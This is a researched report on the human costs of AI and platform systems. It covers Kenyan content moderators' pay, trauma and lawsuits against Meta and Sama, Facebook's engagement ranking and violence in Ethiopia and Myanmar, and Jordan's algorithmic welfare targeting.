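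Content moderators decide whether posts break a platform's rules and label them accordingly. Software supplies the items one after another. *The human cost of keeping social media clean* (Odongo, 2026) cites medical reports that workers at first had 70 seconds per item and later 50. At 50 seconds each, a moderator would review 576 items in eight hours without a break. A former moderator for one subcontractor told The Guardian that the system allowed no skipping and required at least 15 seconds of viewing, according to DW's *Africa's content moderators want compensation for job trauma*.

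Data labellers describe text, images, audio or video so that a model can learn from them. In *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, Michael Geoffrey Asia told Koebler (2026) that he spent eight hours a day annotating every frame of pornographic videos. He then started a second job, sending sexual messages to lonely strangers as the human behind an AI sex bot. Software often manages the workers. AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* describes putting people "on the bench", or suspending them without pay while they remain on call.

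The labels then go back to the client. Suppose a developer wants a chatbot to stop describing sexual violence. Workers read a large number of passages and mark each one by type. The developer uses the labeled passages to train a classifier, a program that predicts the labels of new passages. The developer can then use the classifier to block the chatbot's worst answers or to remove similar passages from the next model's training text. A platform such as Facebook can train its filters on moderators' decisions about posts in much the same way.

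OpenAI hired Sama to label data for ChatGPT's safety. Abdelkadir and colleagues write that OpenAI sent the company written descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence for workers in Kenya to label, citing 2023 reporting by the journalist Billy Perrigo. Condia's *OpenAI and Meta’s AI outsourced jobs in Kenya* reports that workers labelling data for OpenAI and Meta earned about two dollars an hour, a fraction of what the outsourcing firms received.

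This is why advocates treat the work as a test of the safety agenda. A chatbot user is less likely to see a graphic description of abuse because somebody in Nairobi has read many of them. If safety means reducing the harm that AI does to people, it is hard to see why only the user's distress should count. However, most of the medical and legal evidence comes from Facebook moderation, and platforms needed moderators before people had chatbots. The evidence is therefore more relevant to how technology companies buy safety in general than to frontier models.

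The workers have organised in two groups. In May 2023 more than 150 moderators who had worked on content for Meta, OpenAI and TikTok's owner ByteDance formed a union. The Data Labelers Association, of which Asia is secretary general, campaigns for better pay and benefits, proper mental health care and an end to the strictest non-disclosure agreements.

### What the work pays

The best-known figure for Kenyan moderators' pay is 414 dollars, or 60,000 shillings, a month. It comes from moderators who were suing Meta and spoke to the Associated Press for ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*. They described viewing horrific content eight hours a day. Over 22 eight-hour days a month, their pay works out to about 2.35 dollars an hour, close to the 2.20 dollars in their court papers. According to the same papers, moderators in other countries were paid 18 to 20 dollars an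 hour, roughly eight times as much.

These are the claimants' figures, and the comparison does not adjust for the lower cost of living in Nairobi. Odongo also gives a monthly sum of about 21,000 shillings, around 160 dollars at 2026 exchange rates, which is too low for full-time work at 2.20 dollars an hour. The most likely explanation is that the article combines two groups of workers who sued separately.

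Medical cover may matter more than wages for content moderators. The Standard's *Kenyans working for Facebook paid far less than others, court told* reports a claim in court that a moderator had about 50,000 shillings of inpatient and outpatient cover, less than a month's pay.

Sama's late founder, Leila Janah, defended low wages by arguing that paying people much more would "distort local labor markets". The argument has some merit, because a foreign employer that pays many times the local rate may draw teachers and nurses away from jobs the country needs them to do. But it applies only to wages, and doesn't justify giving moderators less counselling than the work requires or hiding from applicants what the work is.

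### What doctors and researchers found

The medical evidence in the lawsuits comes mainly from the psychiatrist Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi. He examined former Facebook moderators and diagnosed more than 140 of them with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and other conditions, including depression and anxiety. CNN's *Facebook inflicted ‘lifelong trauma’ on Kenyan content moderators* reports that the diagnoses were filed with the labour court on 4 December 2024. According to Odongo, 81 percent of the people Kanyanya evaluated had severe or extremely severe PTSD. At least 40 were misusing alcohol, drugs or medicines such as sleeping pills. Four had developed an aversion to patterns of small holes after seeing holes in decomposing bodies.

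Kanyanya examined people who were suing, and the reports support their side of the case. The sickest workers were probably the most likely to sue, so 81 percent is not an estimate for moderators in general. Still, selection cannot explain everything. The hub had about 260 moderators when the mass dismissal began. If the 140 all came from that group, more than half of it was ill, even if everyone else was healthy.

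The cause is harder to establish. Kanyanya attributed the illnesses mainly to the content. But many of these people had moved to a foreign country and then lost their income and, in some cases, their right to work there. News Central's *Former Facebook Moderators in Kenya Sue Over Mental Health* quotes an affidavit in which Kanyanya states that the examinations took place about a year after the moderation work stopped. The delay makes it less likely that the illnesses were a passing reaction to the videos, but a year of unemployment may also have contributed to them.

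Abdelkadir and colleagues gathered evidence outside the lawsuits. They surveyed 134 moderators from 12 African countries, mostly people who worked or had worked on Meta or TikTok content, and then interviewed 15 of them. The survey used CORE-10, a ten-question scale of psychological distress on which more than 20 points indicates moderate-to-severe distress. These were the average scores, with two comparisons that the researchers took from other studies:

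| Group | Average distress score |
|---|---|
| General population | 9.9 |
| 160 moderators in Asia, Europe and the Americas | 10.7 |
| 134 African moderators | 21.9 |
| Current TikTok moderators in Africa | 17.2 |
| Former TikTok moderators in Africa | 21.1 |
| Meta moderators in Africa, all former | 25.9 |

The gap between the African moderators and the others is very large, but it comes from separate surveys that recruited people differently. Abdelkadir and colleagues distributed flyers in moderators' online groups, where people with grievances may be more active. Some of the 49 former Meta moderators may also be petitioners, so the survey may not be fully independent of the court evidence. The research team included former moderators, one of them a clinical psychologist. This probably helped the team win trust and ask better questions, but it also gave some of them a stake in the subject.

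In the survey, distress rose with the frequency of exposure to graphic content, by about 0.9 points for each step on a seven-step scale. Former moderators who had found other work scored 4.1 points lower on distress than those without a job. Unemployment may increase distress, or the most distressed people may be unable to find work, and a single survey is not enough to establish which. The same problem affects the comparison of former and current TikTok moderators, because the most distressed moderators may be the first to leave.

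In the interviews, moderators described pressures that blurring tools would not remove. Job advertisements used terms such as "customer service", and some people learned what the work was only on the first day of training. Employers brought moderators to Kenya and other countries on short permits, which expired while longer ones were pending. A moderator whom the researchers call Badru described fearing the sight of police officers, because they asked anyone without valid papers for money. Non-disclosure agreements kept people from talking about any of this.

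### One worker's petition

Daniel Motaung came from South Africa in 2019 to work for Sama in Nairobi. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta & Sama lawsuit (re poor working conditions & human trafficking, Kenya)*, Motaung took the job after answering a misleading advertisement, developed PTSD and severe depression, and lost the job soon after trying to form a union. Sama said it dismissed Motaung for bullying and coercing colleagues.

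Motaung filed a petition against Sama and Meta on 10 May 2022. It relies on Kenya's constitution, which protects dignity, privacy, freedom of association and expression, fair pay and reasonable working conditions. It also alleges forced labour and human trafficking, claiming that Sama brought people to Nairobi with false job descriptions. Motaung wants compensation for current and former staff, the pay scale and health care that Meta's employees get, protection for unions and an independent human rights audit of the office.

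Meta argued that it had never employed Motaung and that a Kenyan court had no jurisdiction over a company not registered there. In February 2023 Justice Jacob Gakeri refused to remove Meta from the case. Accounts of his reasoning differ. Nothias, a scholar at New York University, attributes the decision partly to Meta's sale of products and advertising in Kenya. According to JURIST's *Kenya Employment and Labour Court rules allows former Facebook moderator to continue* (2023), Motaung failed to show that Meta's companies operated in the country, but the judge held that anyone accused of violating a petitioner's rights can be made to answer, even without a contract.

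Outsourcing puts another company between the worker and the client, and a worker who relies on the employment contract can normally sue only that company. If JURIST is right, Motaung was able to sue the client as well by bringing a rights claim in a constitutional petition.

### The mass-dismissal case

In January 2023, Sama and Meta announced that moderation at the Nairobi hub would end. Sama gave economic reasons. In March, 43 moderators sued, calling the redundancies unlawful. They also alleged that Meta had told Majorel, the new contractor, not to hire anyone who had worked at Sama. The number of petitioners later rose to about 185.

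The moderators won several early rulings. The Star's *Court rules Meta can be sued in Kenya over alleged unlawful redundancies* (2023) reported that on 20 April 2023 Justice Matthews Nduma held that the labour court could hear the case, and stopped the companies from ending the contracts in the meantime. In June Justice Byram Ongaya ordered that the moderators keep their jobs and pay, and that Meta provide medical and psychiatric care. He treated Meta as their "true employer", in part because the moderators worked on Facebook's own software. Foxglove (2023), a British non-profit that supports the moderators, took the ruling as proof that the redundancies were a sham. But these interim orders applied only until a full hearing.

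The court's orders also proved hard to enforce. The moderators told the court that they had not received the pay it had ordered. In December 2023 the court declined to hold Meta and the contractors in contempt, and a judge said the companies had done what they thought was lawful, according to DW's *Kenya*. By then, mediation under Willy Mutunga, a former chief justice, had failed. Mercy Mutemi, the moderators' lawyer, accused the companies of using it to buy time.

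In September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal dismissed Meta's appeals in both cases. This is the most important ruling so far because it means a foreign company can face trial in Kenya over the treatment of workers it hired through a contractor. The judges ruled only on jurisdiction and left the claims themselves for trial. Meta then asked to halt the mass-dismissal case so that the company could go to the Supreme Court, but Justice Nduma refused.

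Reports differ on how much the moderators are seeking. The Associated Press gives a figure of 1.6 billion dollars. News Central lists claims for forced labour, mental distress and discrimination that total 80 million shillings a person, or about 116 million dollars for 187 people. Because the two totals differ more than tenfold, it is best not to use either to measure the harm.

### Delay and a misleading headline

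Both groups expected rulings on 12 February 2026. The court postponed them without giving a new date, allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reported. One of the petitioners, Kiana Monique Arendse, said the long case had made it harder to find work and support a family.

In April 2026, the court ruled only on preliminary points. Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026), published on 22 April, reports that a Meta executive, Laura O'Hanlon, must appear for cross-examination on a sworn statement, as must people who gave statements for Sama and for Kenya's occupational safety authorities. The court also refused Sama's request to throw out an amended version of Motaung's petition. Mutemi said the decision opened the way to a proper hearing, for which the court had not yet set a date. A widely circulated allAfrica summary of 27 April, carried in Ground News'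 *Kenya* (2026), made the ruling sound final by saying that the court had ruled in favour of 187 former moderators over alleged violations of their labour rights.

The same month, Sama announced that it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi because Meta had ended its contract, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). Thirty former workers have since sued both companies, as Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (2026). Their claim is more closely tied to AI development than the earlier ones, because some of them labelled recordings from Ray-Ban Meta smart glasses to train Meta's AI. One worker says that the tasks were entirely sexual from the first day, that some of the material showed children, and that managers responded to a protest with a non-disclosure agreement. Another document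 in the case bars departing staff from discussing the work for five years.

The workers want the court to declare the non-disclosure agreement void and to award them 3.6 billion shillings, or 100 million each, which implies 36 claimants. No court has tested any of these allegations yet.

In November 2026 the petitioners in the older cases were still waiting for a judgment on the merits. Ngugi (2026) reported in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* that the Oversight Lab, an African human rights organisation, called that month for compensation, investigations of the companies and tighter regulation of outsourcing. More than four years after Motaung went to court, nobody has received a final remedy. Su's doubts about enforcement look justified here, even though the workers have won most of the arguments about jurisdiction.

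### Are these jobs better than the alternatives?

Meta and the contractors deny wrongdoing. Meta told Reuters in 2022 that it required its partners to provide "industry-leading pay, benefits and support" and regularly commissioned independent audits (Mersie 2022). Sama says that it obeyed Kenyan labour law and offered mental health services. In court, the companies pointed to on-site professionals whose job was to look after the moderators. Abdelkadir and colleagues' interviewees found such programmes inadequate. But in an earlier survey of moderators at an Asian contractor, about 61 percent said that the wellness service made them feel valued or heard, which suggests that such support need not always fail.

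There is also a broader economic defence of this work, which is that Kenya has many educated young people and too few formal jobs. About 35,000 people work in outsourcing, and the consultancy Genesis estimates that the number could reach 100,000 within three or four years if the government helps, according to The Star's *Can Kenya attract the outsourcing jobs of the AI future?* (2025). Vellum's *Redefining labour in the age of AI* describes both the workers' complaints and the competition Kenyan firms face from established rivals in India and the Philippines. Clients can leave if Kenya makes the work more expensive. Meta moved moderation to Ghana, where workers reported depression, threats and a suicide attempt, according to Wilmot and Hall's *Ghana* (2025). Nobody has shown that the lawsuits caused the move, but the workers in Nairobi lost their jobs, and those in Ghana do not seem to have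 been better protected.

This is a serious argument, and the advocates' case is weaker when they ignore it. A person who chooses 414 dollars a month over unemployment may be choosing sensibly, and outsiders should be careful about taking that choice away. But the choice supports the argument only if the person knew what the job involved. It also matters how long the harm lasts, because two years of wages may not be worth several years of being too ill to hold another job. To settle the question, researchers would have to compare moderators with similar young Kenyans who took other work, and neither Kanyanya nor Abdelkadir and colleagues did that.

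A bargain that leaves both sides better off can still be unfair if one side takes nearly all the gain. Workers could compete for these jobs on wages while every country required honest job advertisements, valid work permits and treatment for injuries. Client companies would then have less to gain by moving the work to another country. Governments that now compete for the same contracts would have to agree to this.

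### The government's two roles

Kenya's government is supposed to protect these workers, and it also wants the industry to grow. The ICT ministry calls outsourcing an important source of jobs for young people. In 2025 it reported that the sector had created 19,650 of these jobs against a target of 10,000, according to allAfrica's *Kenya*. *Kenya’s BPO Boom*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), describes a March 2026 event where Kenya's state investment agency and the EU delegation jointly promoted the country to European clients.

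A poor country can legitimately seek employers, but a ministry with a jobs target has a reason not to examine the jobs too closely. Writing about a separate case over Facebook's part in violence during the Tigray war, Gathimba (2026) argues in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that the government has effectively taken Meta's side. The moderators' petition names the attorney general, the labour minister and the director of occupational safety alongside the companies. In the terms of human rights law, the moderators accuse the companies of violating their rights and the state of failing to protect those rights.

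Kenya has also not ratified the International Labour Organization's 2019 convention on violence and harassment at work. Neither have the United States and China, where the largest client companies have their headquarters. The Institute for Human Rights and Business, in *Content moderation is a new factory floor of exploitation*, argues that conditions in the industry breach the convention's standards. A Kenyan labeller told the institute that the only way to raise a dispute was to talk to a supervisor.

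### What a test of the model would have found

A technical evaluation of ChatGPT's filter would have measured how often it caught abusive text and how often it blocked harmless text by mistake. A careful evaluation would also have checked whether labellers agreed with one another. The work in Nairobi may well have been a success by these measures. But a filter can be accurate even if the people who labelled its training data had nightmares, so these measures would not have shown the labellers' condition.

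Some of the harm might have appeared indirectly, as lower-quality labels, because a person who has 50 seconds to judge a post in a second or third language will make mistakes. An engineer who traced those mistakes to the time limit could argue for a longer one. But the engineer's argument would be based on data quality, so it would no longer apply if faster work produced equally good labels, even though the workers would still have a case for more time.

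Better technology could also spare moderators some of the most disturbing material. Researchers have built tools that blur or hide graphic images, and better automatic filters should leave less for humans to see. But these tools would not have got Badru's work permit renewed or allowed Motaung to organise a union.

Under the Guiding Principles, Meta owes the workers a share of the remedy if it contributed to the harm, for example by setting their time targets and monitoring them, but not if it only bought a service from Sama. In a sworn statement, Meta denies that it took part in hiring or dismissing moderators and that its moderation system had surveillance features. The petitioners say this is misleading and that Meta's software tracked their screen time and movements during working hours. An engineer with access to that software could help the court find out who is right.

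## Facebook's ranking system and ethnic violence in Ethiopia and Myanmar

The moderators in Nairobi also reviewed posts about a civil war in neighbouring Ethiopia. In a third Kenyan case against Meta, two Ethiopians and a Kenyan organisation accuse Facebook of leaving up posts that called for violence and of using software that showed those posts to more people. Critics had already made a similar complaint about Facebook in Myanmar, whose army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, out of the country from August 2017. The AI system at issue in both countries sets the order in which people see posts and is much simpler than a chatbot.

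### How a feed chooses what to show

When someone opens Facebook, the software gathers posts from the person's friends, groups and pages. For each post, a model uses past behaviour to predict how likely the person is to like it, comment on it or share it. The software multiplies each probability by a weight the company chose, adds up the results to get a score, and puts the posts with the highest scores near the top.

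In the table's invented example, a like is worth 1 point, a comment 15 and a share 30. The real system uses many more signals, and Facebook has often changed the weights.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Chance of a share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wedding photo | 20% | 2% | 0.5% | 0.65 |
| Accusation against a neighbour | 5% | 6% | 3% | 1.85 |

The accusation scores nearly three times as high as the photo, although it is expected to get only a quarter as many likes. People often respond to posts that alarm or anger them, and the score counts their responses regardless of what they say, so an accusation can rank highly without anyone having programmed the software to favour it. Suppose half of the expected comments on the accusation come from people defending the neighbour. Without those comments the post would score 1.40, so the defenders raise its score by about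 a third and help to spread it.

In early 2018 Facebook rebuilt its feed around "meaningful social interactions", a measure that favoured comments and shares. Gathimba writes that the company then preferred "soft actions" to removing hateful posts because it did not want to lower this measure. The change came after the Myanmar army's 2017 campaign against the Rohingya, so it cannot help explain that violence, but earlier versions of the feed also ranked posts partly by predicted engagement.

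### Why moderation was weaker

A ranking system can work in almost any language because it learns largely from what people click, but a person or program has to understand a post to moderate it. Facebook could therefore grow quickly in countries where it understood little of what people were writing.

Facebook soon had 20 million users in Myanmar. It dominated social media there but had no employees in the country, according to Washington Free Beacon's *U.N. Calls for Myanmar Generals to Be Tried for Genocide* (2018). Techyes (2018) reported that its moderators, who did not speak Burmese, could see very little of what was happening. The font used on many phones, Zawgyi, made this worse. It stored Burmese letters differently from Unicode, the international standard, so software could receive the same word in two different forms.

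Developers had far less labelled text in Amharic and Tigrinya, two of the main languages of the conflict in Ethiopia, than in English. Martha Dark of Foxglove, which supports the Kenyan case, said Facebook had about 25 moderators for Ethiopia in 2021, who covered three of the country's 86 languages (Goldberg, 2026, *Facebook Posts 'Led To My Dad's Murder'*). Meta points out that less than a tenth of Ethiopians use Facebook, but in a country of roughly 120 million people, that could still mean up to 480,000 users per moderator. Meta also says it employs staff with local knowledge and keeps improving its ability to catch harmful posts in Amharic, Oromo, Somali and Tigrinya.

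Speaking the language of a post is not always enough to judge whether it is harmful. Abdelkadir and several of the same co-authors had earlier studied posts from the war in Tigray, Ethiopia's northernmost region, with experts who knew both the languages and the conflict. Even these experts often disagreed at first about which posts were harmful. They settled many of the disagreements by explaining dialect and context to one another, which a moderator with 50 seconds for each post has no time to do.

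### What investigators concluded about Myanmar

The UN Human Rights Council set up a fact-finding mission on Myanmar in March 2017. Its investigators interviewed more than 875 victims and eyewitnesses, according to ARTICLE 19's *Myanmar*. They concluded in 2018 that there was enough evidence to investigate and prosecute senior army officers for genocide. Their findings were mainly about killings, rape and the burning of villages, and social media was a small part of the inquiry.

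In March 2018 Marzuki Darusman, chair of the UN Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar, said that social media had played a "determining role" in the conflict, Time reported. The mission's written findings (2018) were more cautious. The mission called Facebook a "useful instrument" for people who wanted to spread hate, in a country where most users treated it as the whole internet. It described the company's response as slow and ineffective, though improving. It said that how far Facebook posts had led to violence needed independent and thorough examination, and it regretted that Facebook could not provide figures on the spread of hate speech in Myanmar.

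According to The Intercept's *Facebook Brushed Off the UN Five Separate Times Over Calls for Murder* (2018), Facebook repeatedly dismissed the UN mission's complaints about calls to kill a human rights worker. An ordinary user in Rakhine, the Rohingya's home state, had little chance of getting such a post taken down if UN investigators could not.

Amnesty International went further in a 2022 report based on interviews with refugees and internal company documents leaked by the former Facebook employee Frances Haugen. It concluded that Facebook's algorithms had actively promoted anti-Rohingya content and that Meta had substantially contributed to the atrocities and so owed the Rohingya a remedy. Refugees in Bangladesh had asked Facebook to fund a $1 million education project, but the company refused, saying it did not engage in philanthropy.

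One of the leaked documents gives unusually direct evidence of amplification. According to the document, over 70 percent of the views of a video by Wirathu, a Buddhist monk known for attacking Muslims, came from the software's suggestions of what to watch next. But the document dates from 2020, three years after the army's campaign, and covers only one video, so it makes similar amplification in 2017 more plausible but cannot show how often it happened.

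Meta has conceded part of the criticism. In August 2018 it admitted that it had been "too slow to act" (Opinio Juris, *‘The Role of Social Media is Significant’*, 2018). In November, after publishing a human rights assessment it had commissioned, it accepted that it had not done enough to stop people using the platform to incite offline violence. Both admissions were about moderation, and Meta did not concede in either one that its ranking system had caused any violence.

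Hate speech has continued to appear on Facebook in Myanmar since the apologies. Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* reports on a year of monitoring Facebook, Telegram and TikTok, during which researchers found 612 posts that international law allows or requires states to restrict, including 232 on Facebook. Because the researchers were looking for such posts, the count does not show how common they are.

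### The posts about Professor Meareg

Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan, was a chemistry professor at Bahir Dar University in northern Ethiopia. In October 2021, during the war between the federal government and Tigrayan forces, Facebook posts falsely accused him of supporting and funding Tigrayan fighters. The posts also gave his university department and home address. Goldberg reports that other users quickly denied the accusations, but that a second post the next day urged readers to "drink his blood". According to Gathimba, some commenters wanted people to act fast and complained that the posts would only warn the professor.

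His son, Abrham Meareg, says he repeatedly reported the posts through Facebook's online form. On 3 November, about three weeks after the first post, a group of men followed the professor home from the university and shot him dead outside his house. Eight days later, Abrham says, Facebook replied that the posts had broken its rules.

If a court accepts the son's account, that reply is important evidence. It would mean that Facebook's own standards clearly required the posts to be removed. The company had about three weeks to remove them.

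Abrham Meareg also says that the killers justified themselves by quoting what they had seen on Facebook. No court has yet heard this account, but if witnesses confirm it, it would be the case's strongest evidence that the posts influenced the killers.

### The petition in Nairobi

Abrham Meareg, Fisseha Tekle and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan organisation that works on constitutional law, filed a petition against Meta in Kenya's High Court in December 2022. Tekle is an Ethiopian who works for Amnesty International and lives in Kenya. Facebook posts falsely called him an agent of the Tigrayan party, and he says it is not safe for him to return to Ethiopia.

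The petitioners rely on several rights in Kenya's constitution, including life, dignity, privacy and freedom from discrimination. They argue that Facebook recommended incitement, left it up after people had reported it, and treated users in Africa worse than users elsewhere. They want the court to order Meta to:

- stop its algorithm from promoting viral hate, and make it demote incitement to violence
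- hire enough moderators who know the region's languages
- pay into a restitution fund for victims of violence incited on Facebook
- apologise for the professor's death.

According to Katiba Institute's *Court gives go-ahead for landmark case to stop Facebook spreading murder* (2025), the changes to the algorithm should start with the emergency steps Facebook took after the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. This demand is clever because Facebook has already shown that it can take these steps, and the difference between its responses in Washington and Bahir Dar is the petitioners' best illustration of unequal treatment.

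allAfrica puts the fund at 2.4 billion dollars and Nothias at 1.6 billion. Nothias's figure matches the sum the Associated Press reported for the moderators' dismissal case, so someone may have confused the two lawsuits.

Meta asked the court to throw out the petition. It argued that it is registered in Delaware, that the events took place in Ethiopia, that it has no employees in Kenya and that its contractor there stopped moderating in March 2023. It added that Facebook's terms of service require disputes to be heard in California courts. On 3 April 2025, the High Court of Kenya rejected these arguments in *Meareg & 2 others v Meta Platforms, INC* (2025). The judge held that a Kenyan court could consider whether decisions by moderators in Kenya had affected human rights in another country. He also found the questions important enough for a bench of at least three judges.

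The ruling was a victory for the petitioners, but it did not settle what happened. It rests on the work of moderators in Nairobi, while engineers elsewhere built the ranking system. The petitioners reply that the algorithm also recommends harmful posts to users in Kenya, but its link to the country will probably be harder to establish than the moderators'. One question the judge referred to the larger bench is whether Meta's algorithm has "intentional" bias against some regions. A feed that promotes hatred as a side effect of ranking posts to attract comments might badly harm Ethiopians without any intentional bias against their region.

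Meta appealed. Foxglove's *The case Meta has fought tooth and nail to stop* reported a hearing in Nairobi in mid-2026, and in October Dark still expected the Court of Appeal's decision "any day now". The High Court listed the case for 12 November 2026 to hear Meta's objections to new evidence that the petitioners want to add. The judges could not decide whether Meta is liable at that hearing. Gathimba writes that the truce that ended the war in November 2022 has collapsed.

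The delay fits a wider pattern. In Context's *Courts push back on Meta's legal strategy*, the campaign group Global Witness says it reviewed three years of claims about content moderation outside the United States and Ireland and found none in which Meta had accepted the local court's jurisdiction. Global Witness is an interested party in the Kenyan case, and a company is entitled to contest jurisdiction. But a right to a remedy is of little practical use to a family that has to spend four years establishing where it may sue.

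### How much did amplification matter?

Nobody seriously disputes that Facebook carried hateful posts in both countries. It is much harder to show that the ranking system increased the audience for those posts, and harder still to show that the larger audience led to violence.

Some good evidence on how ranking affects what people see comes from Twitter users in the United States. Smitha Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's engagement-based feed with a chronological one and found that the ranked feed showed people more angry posts and more hostility towards political opponents. Users did not prefer the political posts that the ranking picked for them. These results may not hold in Ethiopia, but the mechanism is the one the petitioners describe. To measure it there, researchers would need Facebook's records of who saw each post and why.

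One of the better studies of Facebook's effect on violence comes from Germany, and Opinio Juris discusses it in connection with Myanmar. Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz found that when hostility to refugees rose on Facebook, attacks on refugees rose more in towns where more people used the platform. The difference shrank or disappeared during internet and Facebook outages, which makes it less likely that those towns were simply more violent. The study supports a link between social media and violence but does not isolate the effect of ranking, because an outage blocks every post, however Facebook ranked it.

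The sceptics' best evidence comes from an experiment in the United States. Before the 2020 election, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to move thousands of consenting users to a chronological feed for three months. These users saw less uncivil content, but more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Their political attitudes did not measurably change. This counts against the idea that the algorithm alone makes ordinary people hate one another. It is weaker evidence about a country at war, where a post can do terrible damage without changing the average reader's opinion.

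In Myanmar, the main rival explanation for the violence is the state's conduct. The UN mission traced the exclusion of the Rohingya to the 1960s and found that the authorities had created a climate in which hate speech thrived. Violence in Rakhine had already displaced more than 100,000 people in 2012, when very few people in the country were online. The army also had a large following on Facebook and did not rely on the algorithm to find an audience. In August 2018 Facebook removed the commander-in-chief's account, the army's television network and dozens of other pages and accounts, which almost 12 million people followed, CyberScoop reported. UN investigators later examined 37 removed pages that had no visible connection to the army and found hate speech on 30 of them, according to Prothom Alo's *Myanmar army behind Facebook pages spewing hate speech*. They counted 10,485 hateful items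 in total when they included pages openly tied to the military.

The army would very probably have attacked the Rohingya without Facebook. The platform may still have made the campaign easier by spreading the army's story and making the attacks more acceptable to the public. There is reasonable evidence that it contributed in this way, but nobody can measure how much. Darusman's claim of a "determining role" is stronger than anything the mission later showed.

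A narrower question is whether Facebook posts contributed to the killing of Professor Meareg. Hatred of Tigrayans already existed, and the war made it worse, but the posts identified him and said where he lived. They could have contributed to his death even though most Ethiopians are not on Facebook, because they had to reach only a handful of people willing to kill him. However, he was well known in his city, and armed men looking for him could have asked a neighbour where he lived.

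The claim about moderation is also easier to prove than the claim about ranking. A court doesn't need to decide how the feed works to find that Facebook left up death threats that broke its rules. But it would still have to judge whether removing the posts in time would have saved him. The petitioners' wider demand for changes to the algorithm depends on the evidence that is still missing, most of which Meta holds.

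Removing more posts can also do harm. Experts consulted by Meta's Oversight Board said Ethiopia's own media barely covered the fighting, and people used Facebook to learn about the war. A clumsy filter could have deleted reports of massacres along with calls for them. The UN mission asked platforms to base moderation on human rights law and to respect users' freedom of expression and privacy, according to Sri Lanka Brief's *OHCHR Myanmar report*. More moderators who know the languages would help platforms remove calls for violence while keeping reports of it.

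### A missing remedy or a wrong objective

Advocates of the rights framing cite these cases because they contain so many of its elements: named victims, a company that received warnings, and rights as basic as the right to life. But the victims lack a remedy. The Rohingya refugees did not get their education project, and Abrham Meareg has not received even an apology.

Some AI safety researchers cite social media feeds for a different reason. They worry that a system will pursue exactly the goal its designers gave it and produce results nobody wanted, because that goal only roughly matched what the designers cared about. The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses feeds as an example in *Human Compatible* (2019). A feed that maximises predicted comments treats every comment as a sign that the reader values the post, whether the comment is a congratulation or a threat. If a fairly simple system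 can go wrong this way, researchers have reason to worry about more capable ones. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams et al., 2025) also counts online hatred during the Tigray war as an AI safety risk, but it emphasises deepfakes and AI-generated hate speech, whereas in the Meareg case people wrote the posts and AI helped decide who saw them.

The safety explanation shows well how the harm could begin without malice, but it explains less well why the harm continued. Comments and shares kept people on Facebook, and their attention brought in advertising revenue, so an objective that was wrong for Professor Meareg worked quite well for the company. In October 2021, the month of the posts, Haugen told the US Senate that engagement-based ranking was "literally fanning ethnic violence", and the company's own research supported her. From then on, at the latest, particular people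 were deciding to keep the objective, and a court can ask them to justify that decision.

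## Automated welfare decisions in India and Jordan

Jordan's government ranks families by how poor it estimates them to be, much as Facebook ranks posts by the reactions it expects, and pays cash to the poorest families. The duty-bearer is easier to identify here than in the Facebook cases, because the state itself owes people social security. But it is harder to tell whether a family that gets nothing was excluded by mistake, was left out because of an ordinary budget limit, or had its rights violated.

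### How Jordan ranks poor families

Jordan launched a cash-transfer programme called Takaful in May 2019, while it was cutting fuel subsidies and raising taxes. The World Bank provided loans and technical help. In 2022 the agency in charge, the National Aid Fund (NAF), merged Takaful with an older scheme to form the Unified Cash Transfer programme. A family gets 40 dinars a month for its first member and 15 for each additional member, up to 100 dinars (about 141 US dollars), and some families also get a supplement.

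NAF often cannot observe what a family earns, especially if the parents work informally. It therefore uses a proxy means test, which estimates income from things officials can check more easily, such as schooling, housing and district. *Harnessing Administrative Data for Impact* (Janz and Nimeh, 2025) evaluates the programme using the state's own records and describes how the test works. Statisticians used a 2017/18 household survey to calculate how much each characteristic raised or lowered a family's predicted income, and these amounts became the weights. For each applicant, NAF takes the higher of the estimated income and the income the family reports, then divides it by the number of family members. Families below 119.2 dinars a head qualify, unless one of eleven further rules excludes them.

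One such rule bars families with a car less than five years old. An older car only counts against a family in the estimate, but that can be enough to exclude it. For example, a hypothetical family of five could be excluded if the estimate counts against it the fifteen-year-old pickup it uses to fetch water. The real test has many more indicators and different weights.

| Characteristic | Dinars a month |
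|---|---|
| Starting value for a family of five in its district | 380 |
| Father finished secondary school | +70 |
| Rented flat with mains electricity | +120 |
| **Estimated income without the pickup** | **570** |
| Fifteen-year-old pickup | +40 |
| **Estimated income with the pickup** | **610** |

The pickup raises the family's estimate from 114 to 122 dinars per person, which disqualifies them and loses them 100 dinars a month, although the pickup earns nothing and needs diesel. Reporting a lower income would not help, because NAF uses the higher of the two figures. The family would have qualified under the 123-dinar cut-off NAF originally planned, but NAF lowered it, partly because it lacked money.

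### What Human Rights Watch found

Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023) is the main investigation of the programme. Its researchers conducted 70 interviews between October 2021 and April 2023, 36 of them with people or families who had applied for Takaful. They also spoke to officials and to shop workers who help people apply online, and read 395 posts and comments in two Facebook groups. NAF told them it used 57 indicators but would not give the full list or the weights, which it called internal and "constantly changing".

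In Burbaita, a poor southern village, a woman named Mariam told the researchers that "the car destroyed us". Her family used it to carry water and sometimes could not afford the diesel. A local activist had registered six or seven other people's cars in his own name to help them qualify. High electricity use also counts against a family, although poor families often live in badly insulated flats with old appliances.

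Applicants said the website rejected any application form on which expenses exceeded income, and ten of them had overstated their income or understated their expenses to get the form accepted. NAF replied that expenses could exceed income by about 20 percent. Since NAF uses the higher of the reported and estimated incomes, a family that overstates its income to submit the form may lose its place.

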